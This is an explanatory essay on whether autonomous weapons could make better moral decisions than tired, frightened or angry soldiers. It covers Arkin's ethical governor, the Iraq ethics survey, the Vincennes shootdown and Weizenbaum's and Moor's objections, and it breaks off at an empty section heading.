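# Robotic judgement under stress: whether machines can make better moral decisions than tired or emotional humans

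## The question and the terms it turns on

The debate over robotic judgement under stress is about whether machines could make better moral decisions than people who are exhausted, afraid, angry or committed to a false belief. A moral decision here is one that may wrong somebody, such as whether to fire a weapon, whom to treat first or whom to detain. Doctors, judges and drivers also face such decisions, but most of the debate has been about war, and the American military paid for much of the early work. The US Army Research Office supported the roboticist Ronald Arkin, and the Office of Naval Research sponsored a survey of the ethics of armed robots by a group at California Polytechnic State University.

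A soldier who has been awake for thirty hours sees a figure at an upstairs window at dusk, holding something long and dark. Her patrol lost a man on this street that morning. Someone next to her may die if she waits and the object is a rifle, but she will have killed a civilian if she fires and it is a broom. A machine in her place would have to identify the object in poor light, work out what the person is about to do with it, take account of anyone else in the house, and hold its fire when it could not tell. Whether its decisions count as better depends on the human baseline, which is the performance we compare it with. This could be the performance of a tired, average or rested person, or full compliance with the law. Outperforming the exhausted soldier is a lower bar than outperforming a rested colleague, whom an army can sometimes send instead.

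### Four conditions that impair judgement

Advocates of military robots tend to group together the conditions that impair soldiers' judgement. *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008), a survey for the Navy, described robots as immune to sleep deprivation, fatigue and low morale, and as free of the "emotions, adrenaline, and stress" that make soldiers overreact or commit atrocities. These conditions have different causes, and the list omits one that may matter as much as any of them.

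Fatigue, the loss of capacity that follows long effort or lack of sleep, could lead the soldier to fire because she has lost track of where she is and who ought to be in that house. In *The Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Performance During Continuous Combat Operations*, Belenky, Penetar and colleagues describe a simulation in which five-person artillery teams from the 82nd Airborne Division worked for 36 hours. The teams calculated range, bearing and charge accurately throughout, but after about 24 hours they stopped updating the map that showed what was at the coordinates. They had questioned a call for fire on a hospital early in the exercise, but later they fired without hesitation. More than 62% of soldiers are chronically short of sleep, according to *Sleep Dispatch*, a publication of the US Army's Walter Reed research institute.

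Acute stress is the body's short alarm reaction to danger, with adrenaline and a racing heart. It could lead a soldier to fire before she has finished looking. It does not depend on lost sleep, so a rested soldier will also have it if someone shoots at her.

Strong emotion, such as fear, anger or grief, could lead her to see a threat that is not there, or to want to punish someone in that house for what happened that morning. There is some laboratory evidence for the first effect. In Baumann and DeSteno's *Emotion guided threat detection* (2010), participants had to judge quickly whether a person was holding a gun or a neutral object. Across four experiments, anger made them more likely to mistake neutral objects for weapons, but not more likely to overlook real ones. Baumann and DeSteno did not find this bias with every unpleasant emotion, and traced it to the cues of threat that anger in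 particular carries. Circumstances seem to change the effect. *Understanding emotion in context* reports three studies of students at Northeastern University in Boston after the marathon bombings, one of which began within 24 hours of the attack. In that week, angry participants were worse than the control group at telling threats from non-threats and tended to see everything as threatening. One month and five months later, the pattern was different. Students at a screen are in a very different situation from a patrol, but the results from the week of the bombing are the closer comparison.

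A preconception is a belief someone holds before seeing the evidence, and it could lead a soldier to see a rifle because she expects one. The literature uses the term "scenario fulfilment" for when a person under stress interprets new information to fit what she already expects. The standard example is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser whose crew shot down Iran Air flight 655 in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. The Royal Australian Air Force's *Shoot, Don't Shoot* (2021), a book on avoiding such errors, is dedicated to those 290 people and to the dead from two other attacks. In 1994, American fighters destroyed two US helicopters, known as Eagle Flight, over Iraq, killing the 26 people aboard. In 2015, an American gunship attacked the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital at Kunduz in Afghanistan, killing 42.

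Fatigue, fear and preconception usually occur together in combat, so a report on a single disaster rarely shows which of them caused it. They still need different remedies, because a night's sleep relieves fatigue but may not change a fixed belief. A calm, rested officer can be as sure of a mistaken view of the situation as a frightened one. Likewise, a machine that needs no sleep may still have preconceptions.

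### Distinction and proportionality

Judging that the soldier decided wrongly requires a standard. Both sides of the debate mostly take that standard from the laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, and rely mainly on two of their rules.

Distinction is the rule that attacks may target only combatants and military objects. She may not shoot if the figure at the window is a resident with a broom. The harder cases depend on what people are doing and why. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes these laws, gives several in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). To a sensor, a soldier laying down his weapon and raising his hands looks much like one about to shoulder it, but the law protects only the soldier who is surrendering. A civilian truck becomes a lawful target while it carries troops to the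 front and stops being one afterwards. A civilian who steals weapons from a base keeps his protection if he does it for his own gain, but if he does it to help the enemy, he loses it for as long as he takes part. Governments disagree on whether a white flag means surrender or a wish to talk. If there is doubt whether someone is a civilian, the law presumes that he is.

Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012), in *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)*, state it as a ban on attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Suppose the figure is a sniper and three families are sheltering in the cellar. A rifle shot at the window may then be lawful where an artillery shell on the house is not. *The principle of proportionality*, a guide by the Swedish aid organisation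 Diakonia, calls this one of the hardest rules to apply because it balances civilian harm against military advantage, which have little to do with each other.

According to CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited centre for research on cyber defence, the legal standard for an attacker's decision is what a reasonable military commander would decide in good faith on the information available at the time, without hindsight. Whether or not civilians die, the outcome alone therefore does not prove that a decision was unlawful or sound. A comparison of machines and humans on proportionality has to assess their judgement as well as the results.

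### What "autonomous" means

"Autonomous" has a modest meaning in this field. Arkin notes that he does not use it as philosophers do, to describe a being with free will. Lin and colleagues call a machine autonomous if, once activated, it can operate in the real world without outside control for extended periods, at least in some areas of operation. An autonomous weapon is usually defined more narrowly, as one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action.

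By that definition, the landmine is a very old autonomous weapon. Its sensor responds to weight, so its "target profile" is anything heavy enough, whether a soldier or a child. The ICRC therefore counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons. However, the scope clause of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, reproduced in GlobalSpec's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, excludes them.

Close-in guns on warships detect an incoming missile and fire at it faster than a crew could, while an operator watches and can call off the attack. Like these guns, most autonomous weapons in use today attack missiles, radars or ships in places without civilians, and a person supervises them in real time. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes others that range further, such as the Israeli Harpy drone, which from the early 1990s could find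 and destroy enemy radar emitters, and the Russian V2U of 2025, which reportedly uses AI to perceive, choose and attack targets with no operator involved.

The Pentagon classifies such systems by the operator's role. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon selects and attacks targets by itself, but the operator can override it. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes wording that already counts this kind of weapon as autonomous. The most autonomous weapons operate without supervision. People outside the Pentagon often speak instead of a human "in the loop", who must approve each attack, or "on the loop", who can only intervene.

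Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on the rules for its use as well as its hardware. Anduril, an American arms company, makes a drone called the Altius that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final call on each target. The manufacturer of the Turkish Kargu-2 also says that a human performs the strike, but some analysts believe the drone attacked retreating forces in Libya with no data link to an operator. American rules are looser than many people suppose. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that US policy does not require a human in the loop. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that, as Just Security notes, has no agreed definition.

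### Coded rules and learned patterns

A weapon's degree of autonomy doesn't determine how it selects targets. In a coded system, programmers specify the conditions for firing. A ship's gun might fire at any object that approaches above a certain speed, is on a collision course with the ship, and isn't sending the radio signal of a friendly aircraft. The ICRC says that air-defence systems generally use simple rules like this. An engineer can read the rule and work out what the gun will do with any given input. The danger is a case that nobody foresaw, such as a friendly aircraft whose transmitter has failed.

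A learned system starts from examples. Developers show it many correctly labelled pictures of people with rifles and people with brooms, and the software adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match the labels, without anyone writing a definition of a rifle. The language models behind today's chatbots also learn from examples, mostly text. Such systems can handle more variety than any list of rules could cover, but their makers often cannot say why an image produced a particular answer, and a scene unlike anything in the training data may produce a confident mistake. The ICRC regards a weapon as indiscriminate by nature if its user cannot understand, predict or explain what it does, and wants a treaty to ban such weapons.

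In the window example, a machine would probably combine a learned component that recognises the rifle with a coded rule that forbids firing at anyone without one. The rule would be only as reliable as the recognition. An instruction to hold fire when in doubt would also need a numerical threshold. Someone has to choose whether the machine may shoot when the estimated chance of a rifle is 90%, or only when it is 99%. That choice is also a moral decision, but a rested engineer can make it months in advance.

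### Three claims in one

"A machine would decide better" can mean three things, and evidence for one of them may be worthless for the others.

The claim that machines make better moral decisions than tired or emotional humans can mean that machines make fewer factual mistakes, such as about whether an object was a rifle or whether anyone was in the cellar. Researchers can test this claim with staged scenes or old recordings, because they know the true answer and can count the errors made by machines and humans.

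It can also mean that machines make better moral judgements. If a soldier and a machine both correctly see a boy of about twelve with a rifle across his knees, a sharper camera would not help either of them decide what to do. To compare their decisions, a researcher needs a standard for the right answer. That standard could come from law, a panel of experts or ordinary people's verdicts, and critics can dispute each of these. Lin and colleagues partly avoid this problem by aiming for a robot that breaks the laws of war less often than soldiers do, rather than a perfectly ethical one. They call this a low but important standard.

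The claim that machines can make better moral decisions can also mean that people ought to let them decide. Error rates are relevant to that claim but cannot settle it, because it also depends on who is responsible for a wrongful death and what we owe the person being targeted. Sparrow's *Robots and Respect* reviews the exchange between Arkin and his critics, then looks for a principled objection to autonomous weapons in just war theory, the philosophical tradition on when and how one may fight. Sparrow finds the case that such weapons are evil in themselves weaker than some critics have maintained, but still strong enough to support a ban. People may also allow a machine to act without thinking it capable of moral judgement, as navies do when they let guns fire at missiles automatically.

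Arkin holds that robots without fear or fatigue could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum held that computers lack the moral knowledge such decisions require, however fast or accurate they are. Some philosophers argue that compassion and dread are part of good judgement, so a machine without feelings lacks something it needs. Others object on principle, as Sparrow does. The ICRC says humans must determine whether an attack is lawful and remain accountable for it, and would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people.

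Governments have not agreed either. In November 2026 the 128 states that belong to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva and failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The convention works by consensus, and JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the mandate was blocked by the United States, which preferred voluntary norms, and Russia, which argued that existing law already covers the matter. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. A group of government experts will draft a text in 2027 and 2028, and the states will then decide whether to make it binding.

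## The case that machines would judge better than soldiers under stress

Arkin argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that it is unrealistic to expect normal human beings, even after training, to keep to the laws of war amid the horror of a battlefield. He is convinced that robots could behave more ethically than soldiers do, though he does not believe they would be perfectly ethical. He would measure the improvement in civilian lives and property saved.

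### Six reasons

Arkin gives six reasons to expect machines to judge better than soldiers under stress. One is that a robot does not have to protect itself. A soldier who sees something long and dark at a window must weigh a resident's life against her own and her comrades' lives, but a commander can order a robot to wait or move closer, and may lose only the robot. Arkin calls this a "first-do-no-harm" strategy in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*. He says armies already teach soldiers to accept risk on behalf of civilians, but some soldiers find this difficult in practice.

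A robot could also carry better sensors than human eyes and ears, such as radar that penetrates walls or instruments that pick up vibrations in the ground. Engineers can leave out the emotions that cloud soldiers' judgement, and a robot need not fall into scenario fulfilment, the tendency of people under stress to interpret new information to fit what they already expect. It could combine reports from many sources before firing, faster than any person could. A robot working alongside soldiers could also monitor everyone's conduct on the battlefield and report violations, and soldiers who knew this might commit fewer of them.

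Only some of these are reasons to let a machine decide. A remotely controlled robot is just as expendable and can carry the same radar, and a robot can monitor soldiers without being armed. The case for autonomy depends on the machine's lack of emotion, its freedom from scenario fulfilment and its speed. Arkin answers the suggestion that a distant operator would do as well by citing press reports that blamed drone crews for civilian deaths in Afghanistan. He also worries about "numbed killing" by operators in Nevada, almost half a world away from the people they attack.

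In *The question of autonomous systems is not why but how*, Arkin (2020) does not include fatigue among his moral reasons for using robots. He mentions that robots can fight around the clock without sleep, but as a reason armies would want them. His moral case is about fear, anger and fixed beliefs. Evidence that sleep loss damages moral judgement would strengthen that case, but it does not rely on such evidence.

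Lack of emotion is also a smaller advantage than it first appears. *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (Sharkey, 2012) quotes a former Pentagon official who said that robots are not afraid, do not forget their orders and do not care if the man beside them has just been shot. Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at Sheffield who wants a ban on autonomous weapons, replies that the same is true of a landmine and of his washing machine. A machine without fear will never shoot out of fear, but it still needs a way to tell whom it may shoot.

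### What troops in Iraq admitted

Arkin's main evidence about soldiers comes from the Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006). Between late August and early October 2006, the team collected anonymous questionnaires from 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq and held interviews and focus groups. The survey focused mainly on mental health, but it was the first in its series to ask about battlefield ethics.

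About 10% of the troops admitted mistreating noncombatants, which Wood (2007), in *Defense Department Releases Findings of Mental Health Assessment*, explains as stealing from them, hitting or kicking them, or damaging their property unnecessarily. The figure therefore does not directly measure wrongful shootings, which are what Arkin most wants robots to prevent. Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, report from the same survey that 13% of soldiers had damaged property unnecessarily and 6% had hit or kicked someone. Since 13% for one kind of mistreatment is more than 10% for all kinds, the two publications must use different counts.

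The answers about attitudes were worse. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect. Over a third of both groups would allow torture to save a comrade's life, and 17% thought that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. According to Arkin's summary, 45% of the soldiers would not commit themselves to reporting a comrade who had hurt or killed an innocent civilian, and neither would 60% of the marines. This is the survey's best support for using robots as monitors.

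The 53% of soldiers who did not endorse dignity and respect did not necessarily reject them, however. Warner and colleagues used a five-point scale for questions of this kind, from strong disagreement to strong agreement, and if the 2006 questionnaire did the same, some of these soldiers may have chosen the middle. Soldiers can also hold an attitude without acting on it. Gale Pollock, the Army's acting surgeon general, told reporters that troops who had such thoughts did not act on them, and credited their leaders and training. Her reassurance is hard to reconcile with the tenth of respondents who said that they had mistreated someone, but she was right that far more people held the attitudes than admitted to the behaviour.

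The connection with anger matters most to Arkin's argument. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report mistreating noncombatants as those with low levels. So were troops who had seen heavy combat and those who screened positive for a mental health problem. Violations were also more common among people with combat experience, particularly those who had lost a member of their team. In a letter quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Fight by the rules, U.S. forces are told*, General David Petraeus, the American commander in Iraq, told his troops that seeing a comrade killed can "spark frustration, anger and a desire for immediate revenge".

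An anonymous survey is a reasonable way to find out whether such behaviour is rare. People have little reason to invent such offences and some reason to hide them, so the real rate was probably no lower than the admitted one. But the respondents decided what had been "necessary", and nobody compared their answers with what had happened. The survey also cannot show that anger caused the mistreatment. A soldier in a violent district meets more hostile civilians, loses more friends and becomes angrier, and the fighting could explain both the anger and the mistreatment. Warner and colleagues note that the 2006 report included no systematic statistical analysis of the factors behind misconduct.

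Later work filled part of that gap. Warner and colleagues studied a brigade of about 3,500 soldiers and found that, of several possible predictors, exposure to combat predicted mistreatment best. Each additional point on a 45-point scale of combat experiences raised the odds by about 7%, and post-traumatic stress disorder made no difference once they had allowed for combat. *Unethical battlefield conduct reported by soldiers serving in the Iraq War* (Wilk, Bliese and colleagues, 2013) found that aggression was most strongly associated with unethical conduct. Its coefficient was 0.30, where zero would mean no association, compared with 0.14 for having witnessed atrocities, 0.13 for fighting and 0.04 for post-traumatic stress disorder. Both studies fit Arkin's view that combat makes ordinary people behave worse, rather than the view that a few mentally ill soldiers are responsible.

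Neither they nor the published ethics findings from 2006 connect misconduct with fatigue. Warner and colleagues describe a training programme that listed sleep among the protections against unethical behaviour, but they did not include a measure of sleep in their analysis. The survey is evidence about anger, grief and combat, and cannot support the claim that tired soldiers treat civilians worse.

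The same training programme complicates Arkin's argument, because its results suggest that training can improve soldiers' conduct. In sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, officers showed their own soldiers clips from war films such as *Platoon* and discussed what the characters should have done. Warner and colleagues surveyed 397 soldiers from the brigade before the training and 421 after it. The share who admitted to damaging property unnecessarily fell from 13.6% to 5.0%. The share who said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant rose from 41.6% to 64.4%, although the later group had seen more of several kinds of combat. The fall in hitting and kicking, from 6.1% to 3.3%, could have been due to chance.

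This was not a randomised trial. The second survey came three to four months after the training, but soldiers who had learned what their commanders expected may have changed their answers more than their conduct. Still, Arkin treats soldiers' behaviour as close to fixed, and about an hour of discussion apparently changed it here. Sharkey concludes that the money for ethical robots should go into finding out where soldiers' moral reasoning fails and into better training and monitoring.

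### Iran Air flight 655

The survey is about anger. Arkin's evidence for scenario fulfilment is the USS Vincennes disaster, and he says only that scenario fulfilment is believed to have contributed to it. The sequence of events shows why investigators proposed it as a factor, and also how much else went wrong.

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. One of its guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so sharply to aim the other that loose objects fell about in the darkened room where the crew directed the battle. The captain, Will Rogers, had reason to fear an air attack. The previous year an Iraqi jet had hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors, and the Navy had blamed the Stark's officers for failing to defend it. Intelligence reports had also placed Iranian F-14 fighters at Bandar Abbas, an airfield that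 military and civilian aircraft shared.

An Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai at 10:17 local time, 27 minutes behind schedule. The ship's Aegis system, which combines radar, computers and missiles, detected it almost immediately. Its recordings show the aircraft climbing steadily inside a commercial air corridor, reaching about 380 knots, and transmitting a civilian identification code.

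The crew, however, labelled the approaching aircraft an F-14 after one operator reported a military code associated with F-14s. Investigators later concluded that he had probably picked up the code from a military aircraft on the ground, because he had left his equipment pointed at the airfield while the airliner flew on. Somebody checked a timetable of commercial flights and missed this one. An officer called out that the aircraft might be an airliner, and Rogers acknowledged him. The ship repeatedly broadcast warnings, mostly on a military frequency that airliners do not monitor, and got no answer. As the aircraft came closer, the sailor relaying information about it called out that it was descending and speeding up. About seven minutes after the airliner took off, Rogers authorised two missiles, which destroyed it while it was still climbing.

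The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had worked properly. Its data were right, but several crew members remembered a descent that never took place. Fogarty's report proposed that the sailor relaying the data, once he believed the aircraft was an F-14, had unconsciously distorted what he saw to fit an attack, which the report called "scenario fulfilment". The idea explains why sincere people made mistakes that were nearly all in the same direction.

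Confusing equipment may have caused the mistake as much as stress did. The ship's large screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing, so operators under pressure had to work out the trend by reading successive altitudes from a small display. Other analysts have pointed to the airliner's track number, the label the ships' computers used to follow it. During the flight, the system had changed this number and reassigned the old one to a distant American aircraft that was descending. Anyone who entered the old number would have read accurate figures for the wrong aircraft.

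A machine in the crew's place would have avoided some of these errors. A program that read altitudes directly from the radar, under the right track number, would have detected the climb. It would also have received the stray military code, because that error came through the equipment before anyone interpreted it. Whether the program fired would have depended on how its designers had programmed it to weigh a military code against a civilian one, a normal climb and a commercial route. The Vincennes case therefore supports a narrower claim than Arkin's. Automation can prevent a frightened person from misreading an accurate instrument, but it does not correct faulty input.

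### The ethical governor

Arkin also tried to build an "ethical governor", software that checks a robot's proposed attacks against coded rules before the weapon can fire. Another part of the robot's software proposes the attacks, and the governor does not look for targets itself. It is named after the device that kept James Watt's steam engine within safe limits.

The governor receives the proposed attack, the output of the robot's sensors, a set of rules, and intelligence from an outside military network. The sensor output must already identify each object, for example as a combatant or a noncombatant, and include how certain the identification is.

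The rules are either prohibitions or obligations. A prohibition specifies when the robot may not fire. For instance, the ban on attacking cultural property is written as a logical condition, which is met when the robot has identified the target and the target is close to a cultural landmark. An obligation, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged", specifies when the mission requires an attack. The software keeps the laws of war in a long-term memory that nobody can alter without two-key permission, and the rules for a particular mission in a short-term memory.

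The governor first turns sensor readings and map data into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the zone where the mission allows attacks." It then checks whether the target has been identified with enough certainty. Next it checks the prohibitions, and any one that applies blocks the attack. If none applies, it looks for an obligation to fire, and without an order requiring it, the robot holds its fire. This makes the design more cautious than a list of forbidden acts alone.

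An attack that gets this far goes to the collateral damage estimator. It starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and tries different positions from which to release it. It discards positions that would break a prohibition and estimates the harm to people and buildings from the rest. It then compares the least harmful option with a limit, which rises with the military importance of the target. If the harm exceeds the limit, the estimator repeats the search with a less effective weapon. If no weapon passes, the governor blocks the attack.

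In symbols, let λ be the certainty of the identification and τ the threshold set before the mission. Let D be the expected collateral damage of the attack, and d(n) the most damage allowed for a target of military importance n. The governor permits the attack only if

λ ≥ τ, no prohibition applies, at least one obligation applies, and D ≤ d(n).

In the prototype, n runs from 1 to 5. At level 1 the robot may attack only if it expects no collateral damage, and at level 2 it may cause a low amount. Levels 3 and 4 both allow a medium amount, and level 5 allows a high amount. These settings and the figures for the weapons were hypothetical.

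One of Arkin's simulated tests covers every step of an attack. A drone armed with four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs finds an enemy convoy inside the permitted zone. A hospital lies to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The control software proposes an attack, as it does in these tests whenever it identifies an enemy. The identification is certain enough, no rule prohibits attacking the convoy itself, and one rule obliges the drone to engage convoys.

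The estimator then begins with the bomb, which has a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy, compared with 20% for a Hellfire. The ban on attacking hospitals rules out release positions from which the blast would damage the hospital. From other positions, it would damage the apartment building, which is more harm than the target's importance allows. The estimator eventually finds a position that spares both buildings, though the people in the taxi may die. The governor classifies this outcome as acceptable and permits the attack.

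In another test, the drone finds enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral in a cemetery. The cemetery counts as a cultural landmark, so the governor blocks the attack and reports the reason. Because the rule protects only the location, it would not have applied to the same funeral in an open field.

The estimator tries a smaller weapon only when the larger one causes unacceptable harm. Once it has found an acceptable position for the bomb, it does not check whether a Hellfire might have spared the taxi, with a lower chance of hitting the convoy. That ordering is a moral judgement, because it puts the success of the mission ahead of the passengers, up to the limit in the table. The table also contains moral judgements, since a person decided in advance how many civilian deaths to accept for a target. In an account by ASIS International, *Are Robot Soldiers More Ethical than Humans?* (2008), Arkin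 gives the example of an important terrorist leader in a taxi outside an apartment building. He says an attack might count as ethical if the target matters enough and the risk to civilians is low.

Sharkey distinguishes an easy proportionality problem from a hard one. The easy problem is to choose the weapon and aim that cause the least harm, and American forces already had software for it. He adds that such software might only mean that a strike near a school kills 50 children instead of 200. The hard problem is whether to attack at all, which depends on what the attack is worth and how it will affect the wider campaign. The governor searches for the least harmful weapon and aim, but it decides whether to attack by looking up a number.

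Someone who fills in that table while rested and unafraid may still do it better than a pilot in the middle of a fight. This advantage of Arkin's design addresses the worry about stress more directly than anything else in his work. However, the person must choose the number without seeing the case it will apply to.

### Who identifies the target

Sharkey's main engineering objection is that the governor is a "back-end system", which relies entirely on information from other systems that nobody had yet developed. If the sensors label a woman in a wheelchair as a tank, the governor will apply the rules for tanks. The certainty threshold also does not help when a system is confident but wrong, as the crew of the Vincennes were.

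Arkin's design assumes that robots will one day be able to tell combatants from civilians and estimate the certainty of each identification. He lists target discrimination among the "daunting problems" that remain, along with recognising people who have surrendered or are wounded. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* he describes the prototype as "baby-steps" and says it is far from something an army could use. The tests show that the governor follows its rules when it has a correct description of the scene. They do not compare it with soldiers or show that a robot could produce that description.

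Arkin and Sharkey disagree about what machines will be able to do. Arkin sees "no fundamental scientific barriers" to a robot that outperforms soldiers morally, though he doesn't expect building one to be quick or easy. Sharkey thought in 2012 that machines might acquire limited visual discrimination, in narrow circumstances, within fifty years. He suspected that human-level discrimination, with common sense and battlefield awareness, might be beyond any computer. He allowed that an unforeseen breakthrough could change his mind.

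Arkin's timetable now looks too cautious. Image recognition has improved enormously since he proposed it, and Russia's V2U drone reportedly finds and selects targets by itself. But selecting a target does not establish that the law permits attacking it. A system that reliably finds rifles would still have to recognise when the man holding one is about to put it down.

Arkin replies by narrowing the task. He argues for robots only under what he calls "bounded morality", meaning that a robot has to meet moral standards only in the situations engineers designed it for. Discrimination is much easier in some kinds of war than in others. A weapon that hunts submarines will meet hardly any civilians, and a military submarine sounds different from a fishing boat. Air combat involves fewer objects to confuse than fighting in a street, and many of them transmit their identity. Robert Sparrow accepts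 this reply in *Robots and Respect*, although he supports a ban on other grounds. If he is right, the claim that robots could never satisfy the rule of distinction is too broad, and critics have to specify which robots would fail to satisfy it and in which settings.

Iran Air 655 shows that a setting is restricted only while civilians stay out of it. The crew of the Vincennes were defending the ship against an apparent air attack, using equipment designed for that purpose, but the target was an airliner on a scheduled route. Civilians flew through the sky over the Gulf, even though it seemed a simpler setting than a city street.

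The missions that Arkin (2015) proposes are also harder than submarine warfare. They include clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding the perimeter of the demilitarised zone between North and South Korea. He would use robots in intense wars between states and keep them out of counterinsurgency, where they are more likely to meet civilians. Simple rules could plausibly work in a strip of land that everyone knows is closed, but a robot clearing a room may find a family inside, and limiting its mission would not help it identify them.

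Restricting robots to places where they could most easily obey the law also keeps them out of most of the places where soldiers most often break it, a consequence Arkin does not discuss. His evidence of human failure comes largely from Iraq, where soldiers fought insurgents among civilians and lost friends to enemies they could not identify. He would exclude robots from that kind of war. Under the sea there are few civilians for an angry sailor to mistreat, so a calm machine has less to improve on. To improve on soldiers where they fail most, robots would have to work among civilians, which brings back the perception problem that the restriction was supposed to avoid.

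### What Arkin would allow

In 2015 Arkin supported a moratorium on deploying autonomous weapons until researchers could establish whether the technology would protect civilians, but he called an outright ban premature. He wanted robots to fight beside soldiers rather than replace them, and he wanted people to be able to override the robots during an attack. He argued that if robots proved better at sparing civilians, there might be a moral duty to use them, and he compared this with Human Rights Watch's position that armies should use precision-guided weapons in cities. There is a separate dispute about whether doing better than soldiers is a high enough standard.

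He also argued that researchers who deny that a machine could ever outperform people morally, even in narrow situations where people are at their worst, would be denying that artificial intelligence is possible at all. This does not follow, because a critic may doubt one ability without doubting the rest. A program can prove theorems and still be unable to tell from a drone's camera whether a man is surrendering.

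His position had hardly changed when he wrote in the *Boston Globe* in October 2020. He still cited the 2006 survey and expected robots to outperform soldiers eventually. He repeated five of his six reasons, leaving out scenario fulfilment without saying why. He added that human soldiers should remain on the battlefield so that "we don't forget how truly horrible war is". He still supported the moratorium until developers could show that the weapons were safe and effective, and a ban if the weapons could not reduce civilian harm.

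Arkin told the technology writer Hyman that he did not know whether the Pentagon intended to use the governor, because researchers hand in a finished project and get "little or no feedback". He told Weng in an interview that his group had developed a version for health care, where the actions to be checked are risky but not lethal.

To meet his condition for ending the moratorium, developers would have to show, before any army had used a robot in war, that it harms fewer civilians than soldiers do. They could do so only in simulations and exercises, with staged civilians and scenes planned in advance. A robot might pass all of these tests and still fail in a situation that its testers had not imagined.

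## The case that computers lack the moral knowledge to decide

Arkin treats the remaining obstacles as engineering problems that better sensors and more testing might solve. Some critics think a machine with perfect sensors would still lack moral knowledge, which is what someone must grasp, beyond the physical facts, to tell right from wrong in a particular case. In their view, it could detect that a twelve-year-old boy is holding a rifle at the window and that three families are in the cellar, without knowing what it ought to do.

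### Weizenbaum's objection

Weizenbaum, who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came to this view through his own program, ELIZA. He wrote it between 1964 and 1966, and it held typed conversations by finding keywords in a user's sentence and turning the sentence into a reply. Its best-known script parodied a psychotherapist who mostly repeats the patient's statements as questions. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum describes his shock at how people reacted. His secretary had watched him work on the program for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. The psychiatrist Colby and his colleagues imagined a computer treating several hundred patients an hour, and described the human therapist as an "information processor and decision maker" with a set of rules. Weizenbaum had assumed that nobody could help a patient without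 entering into the patient's experience.

He concluded that people should not give computers certain tasks, whether or not computers can do them. Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a short summary of the book, explains the distinction between deciding and choosing on which the argument rests. Deciding is a computation, so it can be programmed. Choosing is a product of judgement, which can consider emotions and compare unlike things without turning them into numbers. Arkin's ethical governor decides in this sense, because it compares a figure for expected harm with a limit set for the target's importance, whereas a commander who asks whether a lorry is worth the lives of the family beside it is choosing.

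Weizenbaum would not call a computer's output judgement at all. *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) quotes him describing it as "a logical process which could have only one outcome". This is a weak reason, because a program that picks its answers at random has many possible outcomes, but that does not improve its judgement.

Weizenbaum had a better reason for keeping computers out of courtrooms and psychiatric clinics. He allowed that they might sometimes reach "correct" decisions there, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), his reply to a hostile review by McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, explains what he meant. He saw no limit to the intelligence a computer could in principle attain, and he thought it wrong to declare something impossible merely because nobody yet knew how to do it. But he argued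 that a computer's intelligence would remain "alien" to some human affairs because a computer learns about the world differently from a person. He also feared that patients might come to see themselves as objects. He noted that lobotomy also "cures" some disorders, and asked what harm it does in the process.

He also claimed, more cautiously, that since nobody knew how to make computers wise, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". The word "now" makes this objection provisional, because it would no longer apply if somebody found a way. The objection about alien bases would apply however good the machines became, which makes it harder to defend.

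The philosopher James Moor attacked this argument three years later in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (Moor, 1979). He argued that Weizenbaum had confused a lack of information with a lack of competence. A doctor from outside a tribe may make better medical decisions than anyone in it, and a computer that never has an infection may still be good at choosing antibiotics. Moor also found the word "bases" ambiguous, since it could mean the computer's internal workings or the reasons it could give for its decision. Weizenbaum had not shown that either must always be unacceptable.

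Moor's medical examples suit his argument because doctor and patient usually agree on what counts as a cure. An outsider may identify the bacterium correctly and still misjudge whether a dying patient would want another month of treatment. But the outsider can ask the patient, and Moor's point was about an *informed* outsider. If people can explain the necessary knowledge, the lack of a human upbringing need not prevent a computer from learning it.

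Weizenbaum was also thinking about war, and quoted the political theorist Hannah Arendt's verdict that Pentagon policymakers "did not judge; they calculated". If Arendt was right, keeping a person in charge does not guarantee judgement in Weizenbaum's sense, since people can also treat a war as a calculation.

### Skill without rules

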